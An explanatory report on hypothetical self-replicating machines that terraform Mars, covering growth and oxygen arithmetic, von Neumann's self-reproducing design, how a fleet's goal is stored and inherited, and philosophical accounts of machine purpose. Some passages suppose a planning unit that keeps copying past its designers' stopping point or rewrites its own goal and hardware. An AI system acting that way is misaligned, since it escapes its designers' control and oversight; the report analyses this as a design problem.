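# Self-replicating terraforming machines: how designers set a fleet's goals, and whether the goals last

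## The machines, the mission and the numbers

A self-replicating terraforming machine is a hypothetical device that lands on a lifeless planet, builds working copies of itself from local materials, and works with them to change the planet until people can live there. The idea took shape between 1970 and the mid-1980s in a physicist's public lecture, a NASA summer study and a short engineering paper. It is a useful thought experiment about delegation. The designers send one machine, which becomes billions within a few decades. The machines work for centuries on a world where nobody can inspect each one or repair them by hand. The designers can set the fleet's goals only through the first machine or through signals they send later. Whether those goals could last depends partly on how many machines there are, how many rounds of copying separate the first from the last, and how long the work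 takes.

*Terraforming* means altering a planet so that people can live there with little or no life-support equipment. A *self-replicating system* is a machine or factory that builds working copies of itself from local materials. The *seed* is the first unit, which the designers send from Earth and from which the fleet grows. A system's *replication time* is how long one unit takes to build one copy, and its *closure* is the share of its materials, energy and information that it supplies itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a self-copying machine could be organised in principle, and later authors asked what one could do.

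### From Enceladus to Mars

The physicist Freeman Dyson described such machines terraforming Mars in his 1970 Vanuxem Lecture, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Dyson observed that Mars lacks water and warmth, while Saturn's small moon Enceladus has plenty of ice. In his story, a modest rocket carries one automaton to Enceladus, where it copies itself using dirty ice and the light of the distant sun. It also builds tiny craft with sails pushed by sunlight. A catapult launches them from Enceladus, each carrying a block of ice, and they slowly escape Saturn's gravity and travel to Mars. The ice falls constantly as small meteors, warming the air and then the frozen ground, and within some years Mars has its first rain in a billion years. Dyson thought Enceladus held enough ice to keep the climate warm for ten thousand years.

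He included hardly any arithmetic, but he did assign the copying and the work for Mars to different machines. The automaton on Enceladus copies itself, and the sailboats do the work for Mars. Later schemes gave both jobs to the same machine.

The arithmetic came from a ten-week study that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held in the summer of 1980, published in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). One team designed a factory for the Moon that would grow from a 100-ton seed. Robots pave the ground with melted soil and strip-mine the surroundings. A chemical plant separates the elements, a fabrication section casts and machines the parts, and an assembly section puts them together. A canopy of solar cells covers the factory, and a central computer directs it. The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that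 much, and partly because some of the chemical equipment would not work at a much smaller size. The one-year replication time was also a trial value, and the team called its component figures crude estimates.

These proceedings discuss Mars only in a quick calculation. The team estimated that in 36 years one such seed could grow into an industry that frees 220,000 tons of oxygen a second from the planet's silicon dioxide. After 60 more years, Mars would have 4 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of oxygen in its air, at a pressure of 0.1 bar, about a tenth of the air pressure at sea level on Earth.

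Robert Freitas, who had co-edited the proceedings, then worked through the case in *Terraforming Mars and Venus Using Machine Self-Replicating Systems (SRS)* (1985). He saw no need for Dyson's ice, since he estimated that the Martian ice caps and soil already hold about ten times the oxygen that a breathable atmosphere needs. Even with that ice, the planet would need a global processing plant to split water and release its oxygen.

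### The Mars fleet

The rest of this report uses Freitas's version as the standard case. His seed weighs 100 tons, runs on one megawatt, copies itself in a year and occupies a circle 50 metres in radius, or 7,854 square metres. Mars has a surface of 1.44 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so about 18 billion units are just enough to cover it. Freitas stops the copying at that number.

How long one machine takes to become 18 billion depends on how the machines share the work. If every unit builds only its own copy, the fleet doubles each year, and the time in years is

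T = 1 + log₂ N

where N is the number of units and the leading 1 stands for the year in which the seed unpacks and sets itself up. For 18 billion units the logarithm is about 34, so the job takes 35 years. Units that help one another can go faster. Two units together finish a copy in half a year, three in a third of a year, and so on, which gives

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

The first term is the year the seed spends making the first copy by itself. For large N, the sum is close to the natural logarithm of N plus 0.577, which gives about 24 years for the Mars fleet, or 25 if setting up takes a separate year. Freitas uses this faster rate throughout and calls it the theoretical maximum.

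The second formula is better read as the limit for a fleet in which each new furnace or robot starts contributing as soon as it works, rather than when its own factory is complete. Taken literally, the formula has the absurd result that 18 billion factories all over a planet combine to finish one more in under two milliseconds. At the limit, the fleet grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, compared with 2 for simple doubling. A real fleet would probably grow more slowly than either. Even with simple doubling, half of all the machines appear in the final year.

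A fleet can also run out of room to grow. Two participants in the NASA study, Taneja and Walsh, pointed out that a unit with neighbours on every side has nowhere to put a copy, so a tightly packed fleet soon stops growing exponentially. The team answered that corridors for materials and messages could let the inner units keep contributing to growth at the edge. It also thought transport would be easy, because the edge would advance no more than a few metres an hour. That speed looks too low for Mars. The fleet's last doubling there would move the edge from the halfway point to the far side of the planet within a year, at some 600 metres an hour, which is still only a slow walking pace.

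Once the fleet has filled the planet, it starts making oxygen. Freitas wants a pressure of 150 millibars, which takes 6 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of oxygen, and he proposes to extract it from the metal and silicon oxides in the soil, using roughly 10⁷ joules per kilogram. He assumes that each unit makes oxygen no faster than it made machinery, at 100 tons a year. The fleet then releases 1.8 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a year and needs about 330 years, so the whole project takes roughly 350. Freitas thinks oxygen is much easier to make than machinery, and if units could make it more than 4.4 times as fast as they made copies, the project would take less than a century.

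| | NASA | Freitas |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and replication time | 100 tons, 1 year | 100 tons, 1 year |
| Growth | 36 years | 24 years (35 by simple doubling) |
| Size of the fleet | about 69 billion units (implied) | 18 billion units |
| Oxygen | 4 × 10¹⁷ kg | 6 × 10¹⁷ kg |
| Final oxygen pressure | 0.1 bar | 0.15 bar |
| Time to release it | 60 years | about 330 years |
| Power | 10¹⁷ watts, from satellites | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, on the ground |

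NASA's estimate is 60 years and Freitas's is 330 because NASA's fleet has nearly four times as many units and a third less oxygen to make. NASA's rate of 220,000 tons a second is what a fleet would produce after 36 doublings, with 69 billion units each making 100 tons a year. The NASA team did not consider whether that many machines would fit on Mars. If they had the dimensions of Freitas's units, they would cover the planet almost four times over.

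The length of the growth phase hardly depends on the size of the fleet, since building ten times as many units takes only two or three more years. But a smaller fleet takes longer to make the oxygen. NASA's seed measured 120 metres across when unpacked, a little wider than the one Freitas used. At that width, Mars has room for fewer than 13 billion units, and the oxygen phase takes about 470 years instead of 330.

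Power is the weakest of Freitas's figures. A megawatt spread over 7,854 square metres is 127 watts per square metre, day and night. Sunlight at Mars averages only about 147 watts per square metre over the whole globe, before atmospheric losses. Freitas describes the finished fleet as a solar power source, so its panels would have to convert more than 85 per cent of the light, far more than any solar cell can. The shortage would come in the last years of growth, when the units are packed side by side and have no room to spread their panels. It would matter less afterwards, because the minimum power needed to produce the oxygen is about 3 per cent of that amount. The NASA team had avoided the problem by putting its power stations in orbit.

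Freitas acknowledges that he leaves out nitrogen, which Mars lacks and plants need. On warming the planet, he offers little more than a suggestion that the machines might move rock around the Tharsis volcanoes to steady the planet's tilt and so heat the poles. He assumes the fleet can repair itself but makes no allowance for units that break down permanently over three centuries. By the end, machinery covers every square metre of Mars. He counts this as a benefit, a "fully industrialised planet" with 10¹⁸ kilograms of refined metal or enriched ore to spare, though settlers would presumably want some of the land cleared.

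### Copy, then produce

Freitas lists low cost among the advantages of his method, because once somebody has developed a seed for the Moon, the Mars mission needs only a new growth plan and some reprogramming. This depends on his assumption that every unit is a *general product factory*, able to make anything physically possible if it has the right instructions. The NASA team had suggested that any system with full closure could upgrade itself to that level, but Freitas notes that nobody had proved it.

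His plan for Venus shows how much the assumption makes possible. It uses three identical 100-ton seeds that differ only in their instructions. One goes to Hektor, a large asteroid, and multiplies into a factory that steers the asteroid into Venus to blast away the crushing atmosphere. Another goes to the Moon and makes a sunshade. After about 300 years of cooling, the third lands on Venus, grows into 59 billion units in 26 years and releases oxygen for another 134 years.

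The instruction for Mars has two stages. In the *growth phase* the units only copy themselves, and in the *production phase* they only terraform. Freitas says that the fleet "reconfigures" between the two but does not say what triggers the change. The trigger could be a signal from Earth, a date, or each unit detecting no free ground beside it. The choice matters because much of what can go wrong with the fleet goes wrong at this switch. A unit that misses the switch keeps copying itself. And because the terraforming instructions are not used for the first 24 to 35 years, a fault in them may not show up until the planet is full of machines that have inherited it.

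The two stages also illustrate the distinction in the philosophy of action between a *final goal*, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because it serves some further goal. For the designers, a habitable Mars is the final goal, or close to it. Building the 18 billion machines is purely instrumental, though the fleet spends its first decades on nothing else. Freitas's arithmetic does not depend on whether the machines themselves have goals in this sense or only carry out steps.

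### Why closure has to be complete

Freitas assumes 100 per cent closure, and the scheme cannot work with much less. The NASA team split the requirement into matter, energy and information. A fully closed system can make all its own parts, power the work and direct it. It still takes in ore and sunlight, but nobody has to send it anything.

Getting most of the way to full closure is easy. The team measured the difficulty by the amount of lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of finished machinery. About 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for 90 per cent closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory that used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. So the team thought it might often be cheaper to import the last 5 or 10 per cent as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

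That advice is sensible for one factory on the Moon, but for the Mars fleet, importing one per cent would mean 18 billion tons. SpaceX now delivers about 2,500 tons a year to orbit and is working towards a million, according to *'Pure insanity'* (Gerut, 2026). Even at a million tons a year, launching the imports into Earth orbit would take 18,000 years, and they would still have to be sent on to Mars.

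Replication also makes the fleet hard to supervise. Controllers on Earth could run a single lunar factory, and NASA's team considered that option. But the Mars fleet would have more than twice as many units as the Earth has people. For enterprises on this scale, the team found it hard to imagine anything short of virtually complete information closure, meaning that the machines must run themselves.

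### How far real machines have come

The NASA study set out nine milestones on the way to a general product factory. At the first, a system copies itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies. At the fourth, it needs only raw materials. At the ninth, where the Mars seed belongs, a seed can develop into a general factory on any planet. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, reviewed existing hardware and found only systems that assemble prefabricated pieces, which is the first milestone.

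Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) studied how robots can grow in a more recent experiment, *Robot Metabolism*. They built bar-shaped robots 28 centimetres long with magnets at both ends. Six of them crawled together into a triangle and a star, which joined up, dropped off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In other trials a robot shed a dead bar and replaced it with one it found. The team argues that machines could grow by absorbing parts of other machines. A person at a keyboard gave the commands in all the physical trials, and none of the robots can make a bar.

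Making the parts is the harder half. The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print its own plastic components but not its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics. Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University in Canada, has spent years working on how machines could make these remaining parts. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), he treated the electric motor as the key, because mills, pumps, diggers and printers are all arrangements of motors. His early prototypes worked only partly; one plastic version, for example, had too much friction. Electronics were a bigger problem because a modern chip foundry costs around 10 billion dollars and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. Ellery therefore ruled out solid-state chips and looked at relays and vacuum tubes instead. That would severely limit the Mars fleet, whose computers have to store and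 carry out the instructions. The NASA team had estimated its seed's memory at 272 billion bits.

Since then, Ellery's group has turned simulated lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing in the laboratory, as he reports in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (2025). His research centre, CESER, calls self-replicating machines "the technology of today, not tomorrow", but producing one feedstock is weak evidence for that claim. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) argues that recycling or refining bulk material does not show that a plant can renew its own machinery, and that an industry without people must also replace its precision hardware and measuring instruments. The same study recalculated the output of a published design for off-world manufacturing. With slower printers, less sunlight and one part in five rejected, output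 fell from 24.5 tons a year to 2.24. If the Mars units lost output in the same proportion, each copy would take eleven years and the growth phase more than 260.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, has made the boldest announcements. On 3 February 2026 he wrote that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be "the first Von Neumann machine", able to build a civilisation by itself on any viable planet, as Finviz (2026) reported. In another post, carried by Webull, he put the minimum at about a million robots and a gigawatt of solar power. A gigawatt is a thousand times the power of Freitas's seed, and Musk's figures may be a more realistic estimate of how large an industry must be to reproduce itself. The same month he said that SpaceX was turning to a "self-growing" city on the Moon, which he expected in under ten years, according to Roya News' *"Self-growing" city on the moon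 set to be built* (2026).

The plan that SpaceX presented to investors in August 2026 is ambitious, but less so than the posts. Robots would staff lunar factories that build computing satellites from local aluminium, titanium and silicon, and an electromagnetic launcher would throw the satellites into space. In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026), Patrick Suermann, an outside engineer at Texas A&M University, said that lunar manufacturing was a reasonable idea and would save on launch costs. But the factories would make satellites, not more factories, and Gerut reports that the chips would still come from Earth. Borgue and Hein's 2020 probe design also left out chip-making. The probe could copy an estimated 70 per cent of its own mass, but it carried its microchips with it from the start.

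## Where a self-copying machine stores its goal

A seed machine sent to terraform Mars must store that goal in some physical form, and so must every machine descended from it. Von Neumann worked out a possible form for self-replicating machines in general. He described it in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and his colleague Arthur Burks published the lectures after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

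He started from the puzzle of how living things make copies as complicated as themselves and, over long periods, have more complicated descendants. Machines seemed unable to do this. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete plan of it, plus rules for carrying out the plan, so each generation should be simpler than the last. A machine with a complete plan of itself also looked impossible, because the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

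### Four parts and a description

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts of fewer than a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches and "muscles" that contract. A chain of girders can serve as a punched tape, with a side piece at a joint standing for 1 and a bare joint for 0. Such a chain can encode how to build any machine X, and he called it the description of X, or φ(X).

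The basic machine has three parts. The constructor, A, reads a description and builds whatever it describes. The copier, B, duplicates any description. The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right moments, attaches a description to the new machine and releases it. None of the three can reproduce by itself, but together they can if they have the description φ(A + B + C). Because B copies this description, the description does not have to describe itself, and the endless series of plans never begins.

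So the machine uses its description twice. A follows it as instructions, and B copies its marks without interpreting them. Living cells also have separate machinery for translating genes into proteins and for duplicating DNA. Rocha (2025) points out in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann then added a fourth part, D, which can be any machine at all. In the Mars fleet, D is the terraforming equipment and its operating instructions. D and its portion of the description make up the unit's *task part*. One full copying goes like this:

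| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The unit holds φ(A + B + C + D) | One unit, one description |
| 1 | C starts B, which uses up the description and makes three new ones | One unit, three descriptions |
| 2 | C starts A, which builds a second A, B, C and D from one description and destroys it in the process | Two units, two descriptions |
| 3 | C attaches one description to the new unit and starts it; the parent keeps the other | Two complete units |

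A fleet needs the third description. In von Neumann's simplest version, B makes only two. The parent uses one and gives the other away, so it can never copy itself again. A Mars fleet built this way would gain one unit a year and take 18 billion years to cover the planet. Burks noted that a third copy leaves two complete machines, and the number of machines can then double.

D plays no part in any of these steps. The seed could even leave Earth without terraforming equipment, as long as it carried a description of all four parts, because A, B and C can use that description to build a unit that includes D. The fleet could also put off building D for decades and carry it only as text.

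The description is also easy to replace, since A will build from any description it receives. The NASA team compared this with a virus, which has no machinery of its own but supplies DNA that makes a cell build more viruses. Freitas's three identical seeds for Venus also depend on this ability to build from any description.

### What each copying tests

Von Neumann asked what would happen if one element of the machine changed at random. Applied to a Mars unit, his answer depends on where the change falls:

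| Location of the fault | Effect on copying | Effect on terraforming |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's own A, B or C | This unit usually stops copying | None |
| The unit's own D | None | This unit fails, but its copies are sound |
| The description of A, B or C | Its copies are usually sterile | None in the copies themselves |
| The description of D | None | Its copies and all their descendants have the fault |

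Only a fault in the description of D, the task part, can spread freely. Every unit in the fleet descends from up to 34 ancestors that all copied themselves successfully, and each successful copy was a test of the copying parts. But a unit can copy itself even if its task part doesn't work.

A fault can also stay hidden for an extra generation. The parent builds the new unit from one description and gives it another to store. If B makes a mistake only in the stored description, the new unit will have sound terraforming equipment and would pass a hardware inspection, but the units it builds will be faulty. An inspector would have to check the stored description as well as the hardware.

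Von Neumann said only that such changes are "most probably" lethal. Some faults in A, B or C might just slow copying or waste material, and later units could inherit those faults too.

A stronger objection is that the copying parts and the task part of a Mars unit partly overlap. To build a copy, the unit must separate metal from the oxygen in oxides. If the same furnaces also make oxygen for terraforming, building each copy tests much of the oxygen plant. Designers could take advantage of this by using as little separate equipment for the task as possible.

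Copying does not use some of a machine's instructions, including the orders to stop copying when the ground is full, to release oxygen into the air, and to stop releasing it at 150 millibars. The designers could require each new unit to release some oxygen before it may copy itself. This test would catch broken equipment, but probably not a wrong stopping point. Copying does not need the test either, so a fault could remove the instruction to run it and pass to later generations unnoticed.

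Von Neumann saw heritable changes in D as an advantage because he wanted to understand how machines could become more complicated over time. He suggested that real self-reproduction, unlike the trivial kind seen in growing crystals, should include the ability to pass on mutations. The Mars designers, however, want D to remain identical to the seed's after 34 rounds of copying.

### Program, regulator or planner

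Since D can be any machine, the scheme doesn't specify what kind of goal D contains. "Goal" can refer to a fixed program, a regulator or a planner, and each can fail in a different way.

A *fixed program* is a list of steps. On Mars, the steps might be to heat soil, collect the oxygen, release it and repeat for 330 years. The list doesn't mention the desired atmosphere, and only the designers know what the steps are for. If surface rocks absorb some of the oxygen, the units still stop on schedule, leaving too little in the air. The NASA team illustrated the problem with a literal-minded driver who, when told to drive a bulldozer into a parking lot, does so even if the lot is full of cars.

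A *regulator* holds a measured quantity at a target value, as a thermostat does. The Mars units would measure the oxygen pressure and run their furnaces only while it was below 150 millibars. The goal is the stored number, together with the sensor and switch that put it into effect. If rocks absorbed oxygen, the units would make more. But changing one digit would give them a new target, and a sensor stuck at zero would keep the furnaces running indefinitely.

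A *planner* stores a representation of an outcome and a model of the world, and it chooses actions that the model predicts will lead to that outcome. If the outcome is 150 millibars of oxygen, a planner might switch from soil to ice where the soil is poor, or move work away from a dust storm. It might also calculate that a larger fleet would finish sooner, and keep copying itself when the designers expected it to stop. Only a planner literally has final and instrumental goals of its own. For a fixed program or a regulator, those terms describe the designers' reasons.

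A planner's goal is also harder to preserve by copying. A list of steps or a target number survives if the text is intact and the hardware works, but a planner's goal depends on what its terms mean in the planner's model of the world, which can change while the text stays the same. Rocha makes a similar point about codes in general. If someone uses "lion" to mean "chair", spelling it correctly won't prevent misunderstanding. Copying tests whether the constructor reads its instructions correctly, because a misreading is likely to ruin the copy, but it doesn't test how a planner interprets "habitable".

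The NASA team nevertheless thought a remote factory would need more than a fixed program. Its designers could not foresee everything that might disturb it, so they would have to give the machines goals and the ability to solve problems or regulate themselves. Von Neumann had suggested that organisms survive many faults through similar flexibility, because their parts are independent enough to reorganise themselves and take control in an emergency. He also saw that independent parts can start to work against one another.

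### How a goal passes to the copies

In principle, a machine could copy itself by examining its own body instead of reading a description. Von Neumann thought this would probably fail, because the machine has to send signals into a working part to examine it, and the part may respond by changing itself or its neighbours. A description does not change when the machine reads it. Von Neumann also suspected that complete self-examination would lead to logical paradoxes.

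In the 1970s the computer scientist Richard Laing found designs that avoid the problem, and the NASA proceedings describe them. In one, the machine starts with a built-in routine for making a small analyser. The analyser moves over the machine, identifies each component and its position, and sends this information back to the machine, which uses it to build a duplicate. The machine needs no stored description of itself because the analyser can examine it one piece at a time.

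This method, *self-inspection*, changes which faults a unit passes on. A Mars unit that has lost an oxygen valve would still build copies with the valve if it worked from a stored description, but with self-inspection it would leave the valve out. Damage and makeshift repairs would build up over the generations, including damage to equipment that the units do not need for copying.

The NASA team recommended stored descriptions for real factories, mainly because they are simpler. It saw self-inspection as a useful extra. A unit could compare its actual structure with its description and repair any differences. This would work well for damaged equipment, but if the description were wrong, the unit would alter a sound D to match it. The unit would need a third source, such as a neighbour's description, to determine which was wrong.

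Self-inspection and genetic reproduction are harder to tell apart in software, because a program can serve as its own description. Some researchers had said that the self-copying programs in Tierra, a simulated world, reproduce by self-inspection. Taylor argues in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that they reproduce genetically, as von Neumann's machine does.

A parent could also pass on what it has learned. Taylor and Dorin (2020) observe in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the field, that a machine could copy the state of its "brain" directly into its offspring, which no animal can do. Von Neumann had seen no difficulty in adding devices that would rewrite the description in response to experience, although he thought the idea needed much more analysis. For example, a Mars unit near the pole might learn how to run its furnace on icy soil. Its copies would settle next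 to it and could use the same settings from their first day.

Learning risks changing a unit's goal along with its skills. During the growth phase, a unit that learns could practice copying for up to 35 years without terraforming, and it would pass its habits on to its copies. One arrangement the NASA team listed prevents this. The parent can change its program during its life but passes on only the version it received, so its copies also miss anything useful it learned.

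Designers could compromise by letting each machine pass on its furnace settings while protecting the target pressure from change. This is fairly easy with a regulator, whose target is a single number, but much harder with a planner, whose goal is defined in terms of a model that changes as the planner learns.

### Access to the instructions

The NASA team thought that a basic difference between machines and animals might be whether inherited and learned information are kept separate. An animal's DNA is there from the start and stays fixed, apart from random mutations. Its brain, in the team's simplified picture, starts empty and fills up through experience. The brain cannot read or edit the DNA. A bird can learn a new route, for example, but it cannot delete the genes behind its urge to migrate. A self-replicating machine stores both kinds of information in memory that its own intelligence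 can read and update.

People can now edit DNA with laboratory tools, so the contrast is less absolute than it was in 1980. But a brain still has no internal connection for rewriting the body's genes.

Accessible instructions help the designers by letting them know where to look for the goal. The team noted that biologists struggle to locate selfishness or aggression in the genome, whereas a machine's behaviour comes from its program. An engineer could inspect and correct that program, though this would be harder if the machine had learned much of it than if people had written it.

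The drawback is that the machine has the same access. The team doubted that building the goal into hardware the machine can read but not change would protect it, because clever software can get around such hardware and a machine able to repair itself could probably also rewire itself. Distributing the goal through the whole machine might not help either. Leaving it out of the stored description would not help, since the machine could find it by inspecting itself. The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent self-replicating machine, though it expected that such machines could learn right from wrong and would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than people do.

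This argument applies to machines that can analyse their own workings and have some reason to change them. It does not apply to a fixed program for releasing oxygen. But replication weakens the protection even for simple machines, because each parent has to write its offspring's memory. Every unit therefore contains equipment that can write instructions, whether correct or not. Read-only memory can protect a unit's own instructions, but it cannot ensure that its offspring receive the same ones.

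### Manufacturing and evolving replicators

Taylor and Dorin distinguish self-replicating machines by what their builders want from them. *Maker-replicators*, the kind intended for the Mars fleet, manufacture other products as well as copies of themselves. Their designers usually want them to be predictable and try to stop them evolving. *Evo-replicators* pass on variations, so natural selection can give them abilities nobody designed. Most work on physical machines has aimed at manufacturing, while most software experiments have aimed at evolution.

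Von Neumann wanted his machine to evolve as well as perform tasks, and Taylor and Dorin call it an "evo-maker-replicator". Both abilities come from giving D, the part that performs the task, its own section of the machine's description. Designers can rewrite that section to give the machine a new task without redesigning A, B or C, which handle the copying. A random change to the section can also alter the task without stopping the copying. To prevent evolution, the Mars designers would have to keep errors out of the description, since they could not do it by leaving out a component. Otherwise, variants that copied faster could displace the rest.

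Designers put the goal of a maker-replicator into D, but evo-replicators need no such instruction, since the ones that persist have structures and behaviour that help them survive and reproduce. Taylor and Dorin treat survival and reproduction as the final goals of evo-replicators, and their various ways of living as instrumental goals. They think evolution could produce machines with real agency in this way. They still consider it an open question how to direct evolving manufacturers towards particular human tasks without harmful side effects.

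That would be a good reason to keep evolution out of the Mars fleet altogether, but Taylor and Dorin also doubt that human designers could prepare a physical replicator for every situation it might meet. They think experience in robotics suggests that machines cope better with unfamiliar surroundings if they can learn or evolve. They still expect maker-replicators, which are easier to control but less able to adapt, to come first. Mars has polar ice, lava plains and dust fields, so a fleet that covers all of it may need to adapt its methods from place to place. The designers would have to allow that while keeping the order to stop copying and the target for the atmosphere the same in every unit.

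## Whose purpose the machines serve

An engineer could find the oxygen target in a Mars unit's description and still not know whose target it is. The designers wanted a habitable Mars before any unit existed, but every unit after the seed got its instructions from its parent. A *derived purpose* is one that a thing has because someone else made it or uses it for that purpose. A can opener has one, and so does the seed when it leaves Earth. A unit thirty generations later is a less clear case, because no person has built or seen it, and it may make its own plans.

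### A robot that guards its sleeping owner

Philosophers have argued about this mostly in terms of meaning. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a map is about a town. A map's intentionality is *derived*, since the map is about the town only because people draw and read it that way. Many philosophers think human thoughts have *original* intentionality, which comes from nobody else. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) used a story about a robot to argue that the two do not differ in kind.

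Someone wants to see the 25th century and can live that long only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Her children will be dead by then and her later descendants may not care about her, so she needs a machine to guard the capsule. She puts it inside a giant mobile robot because a fixed installation, though simple, could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway through it. Because she will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, foresee dangers and make its own plans. It may have to compete or ally with other robots on similar missions. Its subsidiary goals could occupy it for a century at a time, and some of them would be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

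*The Selfish Gene*, by the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976), compares genes to the author of a chess program, who cannot help once the game has begun and can only set the computer up beforehand, with a good balance of specific knowledge and general hints about strategy. Genes act too slowly to control behaviour from moment to moment, so they also do their work in advance, by building a nervous system. Dawkins illustrated the time lag with the novel *A for Andromeda*, in which aliens too far away to hold a conversation transmit the plans for a computer instead. The Mars designers are in much the same position as the programmer because of the number of machines and the length of the work. Distance alone would not stop controllers on Earth from stepping in, since a radio signal takes only 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars.

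Dennett drew on Dawkins's picture, in which natural selection shaped human bodies and brains as ways of preserving genes. Many people's first reaction to the robot is that its purposes are only derived, because all its planning exists to protect its owner. By the same reasoning, human purposes are derived too. Dennett accepted this, and he didn't think it made human purposes any less real. People can ignore the survival of their genes and choose other aims, and a sufficiently capable robot might treat its owner's survival the same way.

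John Searle, Dennett's main opponent, held that a program cannot give a machine original meaning. In his best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese gives sensible answers in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, without understanding any of the symbols. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same situation, though he allowed that some other kind of artificial system might really think. Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle about artefacts. When Dennett gave a vending machine that accepts a fake coin as a simple case of error, Fodor called it irrelevant because such a machine has no meaning of its own to get wrong. On this view, a planner on Mars would only behave as if it wanted oxygen.

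Fred Dretske took a position in between. He thought a machine could not have original meaning when it was new but might acquire it by learning. A polar unit that had learned to run its furnace on icy soil could have meanings of its own. Dennett objected that nobody can say when the learning period ends and the meaning becomes fixed. He added that if learning can create meaning within one lifetime, natural selection could do the same over many. Dretske's distinction between new machines and those that have learned is even harder to apply to the Mars fleet, because a parent can pass its learned settings straight to its copies.

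The weak point in Dennett's argument is where the chain of derivation ends. Genes and natural selection have no thoughts, and Dennett himself asked how literal purposes could come from metaphorical ones. He answered that the chain has to stop somewhere, and that an unthinking process is a good place for it to stop. A follower of Searle can reply that natural selection never meant anything, so human meaning must start with humans rather than derive from natural selection. The robot is different, on this view, because its maker did have something in mind. In *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett 1994), Dennett wrote that he was surprised philosophers had dismissed his view as too radical when the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But one can accept all the biology and still make Searle's reply.

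The dispute over whether the machines really want anything hardly matters for predicting what the fleet will do, because a planner that wants oxygen and one that only behaves as if it does would mine the same crater. It matters more for what people might owe the machines.

### What earlier copies did

Dennett's robot is a single machine, whereas the Mars units are copies of copies. The theory in Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) suits them better because it defines a thing's function by its history. On this view, a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and pass on the genes for hearts.

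Roughly, a thing has what Millikan calls a *proper function*, F, if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, they did F partly because of features it has copied, and it exists partly because they did F. A thing can also have F as a *derived* proper function if some device has the job of bringing about F and normally does so by making things of this kind. Millikan thinks human intentions have functions that match their content, so a tool can get its function from its maker's intention.

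This theory explains how broken things can still have purposes. A can opener that cannot open any can is still for opening cans, and a diseased heart is still for pumping. Likewise, a Mars unit with a broken furnace is defective, not just a different kind of machine. Theories that consider only what a thing can do now have trouble explaining this. More strangely, the theory implies that if atoms happened to come together as an exact duplicate of a Mars unit, none of the duplicate's parts would have a function, even though it could release as much oxygen as the original. Millikan accepts this result because she is describing what purposes are in the actual world. She compares the duplicate to fool's gold.

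The seed has no ancestors, so all its functions come from the designers. The copying equipment in later units soon has functions of its own as well, since each constructor exists because earlier constructors worked. The furnace splits oxides into metal and oxygen, and the designers included it mainly for the oxygen. But during the growth phase, the units need metal to build their copies, so after thirty generations the furnace exists because earlier furnaces supplied metal. On Millikan's account, its function is now to make metal as well as oxygen, and the two functions can conflict. For example, a change that produced more metal but wasted some oxygen would be an improvement in making metal and a fault in making oxygen.

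Releasing oxygen never gains a function in this way. In Freitas's plan, the machines stop copying themselves before they start terraforming, so no unit exists because an earlier one terraformed anything. That purpose depends entirely on the designers, however many generations pass. A rule that each unit must release some oxygen before it may copy itself would change this, because releasing oxygen would then be part of the reason later units exist.

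### New owners, wrong planets and dead designers

A machine's derived purpose can easily change when its owner does. Dennett's example is a coin detector from an American drinks machine that is moved to Panama. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines cannot distinguish the two. Nothing inside the detector changes, but in Panama an American quarter counts as a fake. If a local drinks company chose the detector because it recognises quarter-balboas, recognising them is its function from the first coin it receives there.

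Suppose a mining company takes over the Mars fleet for its metal. Dennett would say that the units are now for making metal and that the oxygen is waste. On Millikan's theory, the company's intentions can also give the units a new function, though this does not erase their history. But a unit whose planner still stores the goal of a habitable Mars will keep making air. The takeover changes what counts as a fault, while changing what the unit does requires the company to rewrite its instructions.

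The seed might also miss Mars and land on the Moon. The lunar soil is full of oxides, so the seed could multiply there and release oxygen, but the Moon's gravity is too weak to hold an atmosphere permanently. On Millikan's account, the units still have the function of making Mars habitable and are failing at it, as a mating display may fail to attract a mate. Dennett says that if the coin detector had reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance of a coin would mean nothing until somebody saw a use for it, and the same would presumably be true of the lunar fleet's work.

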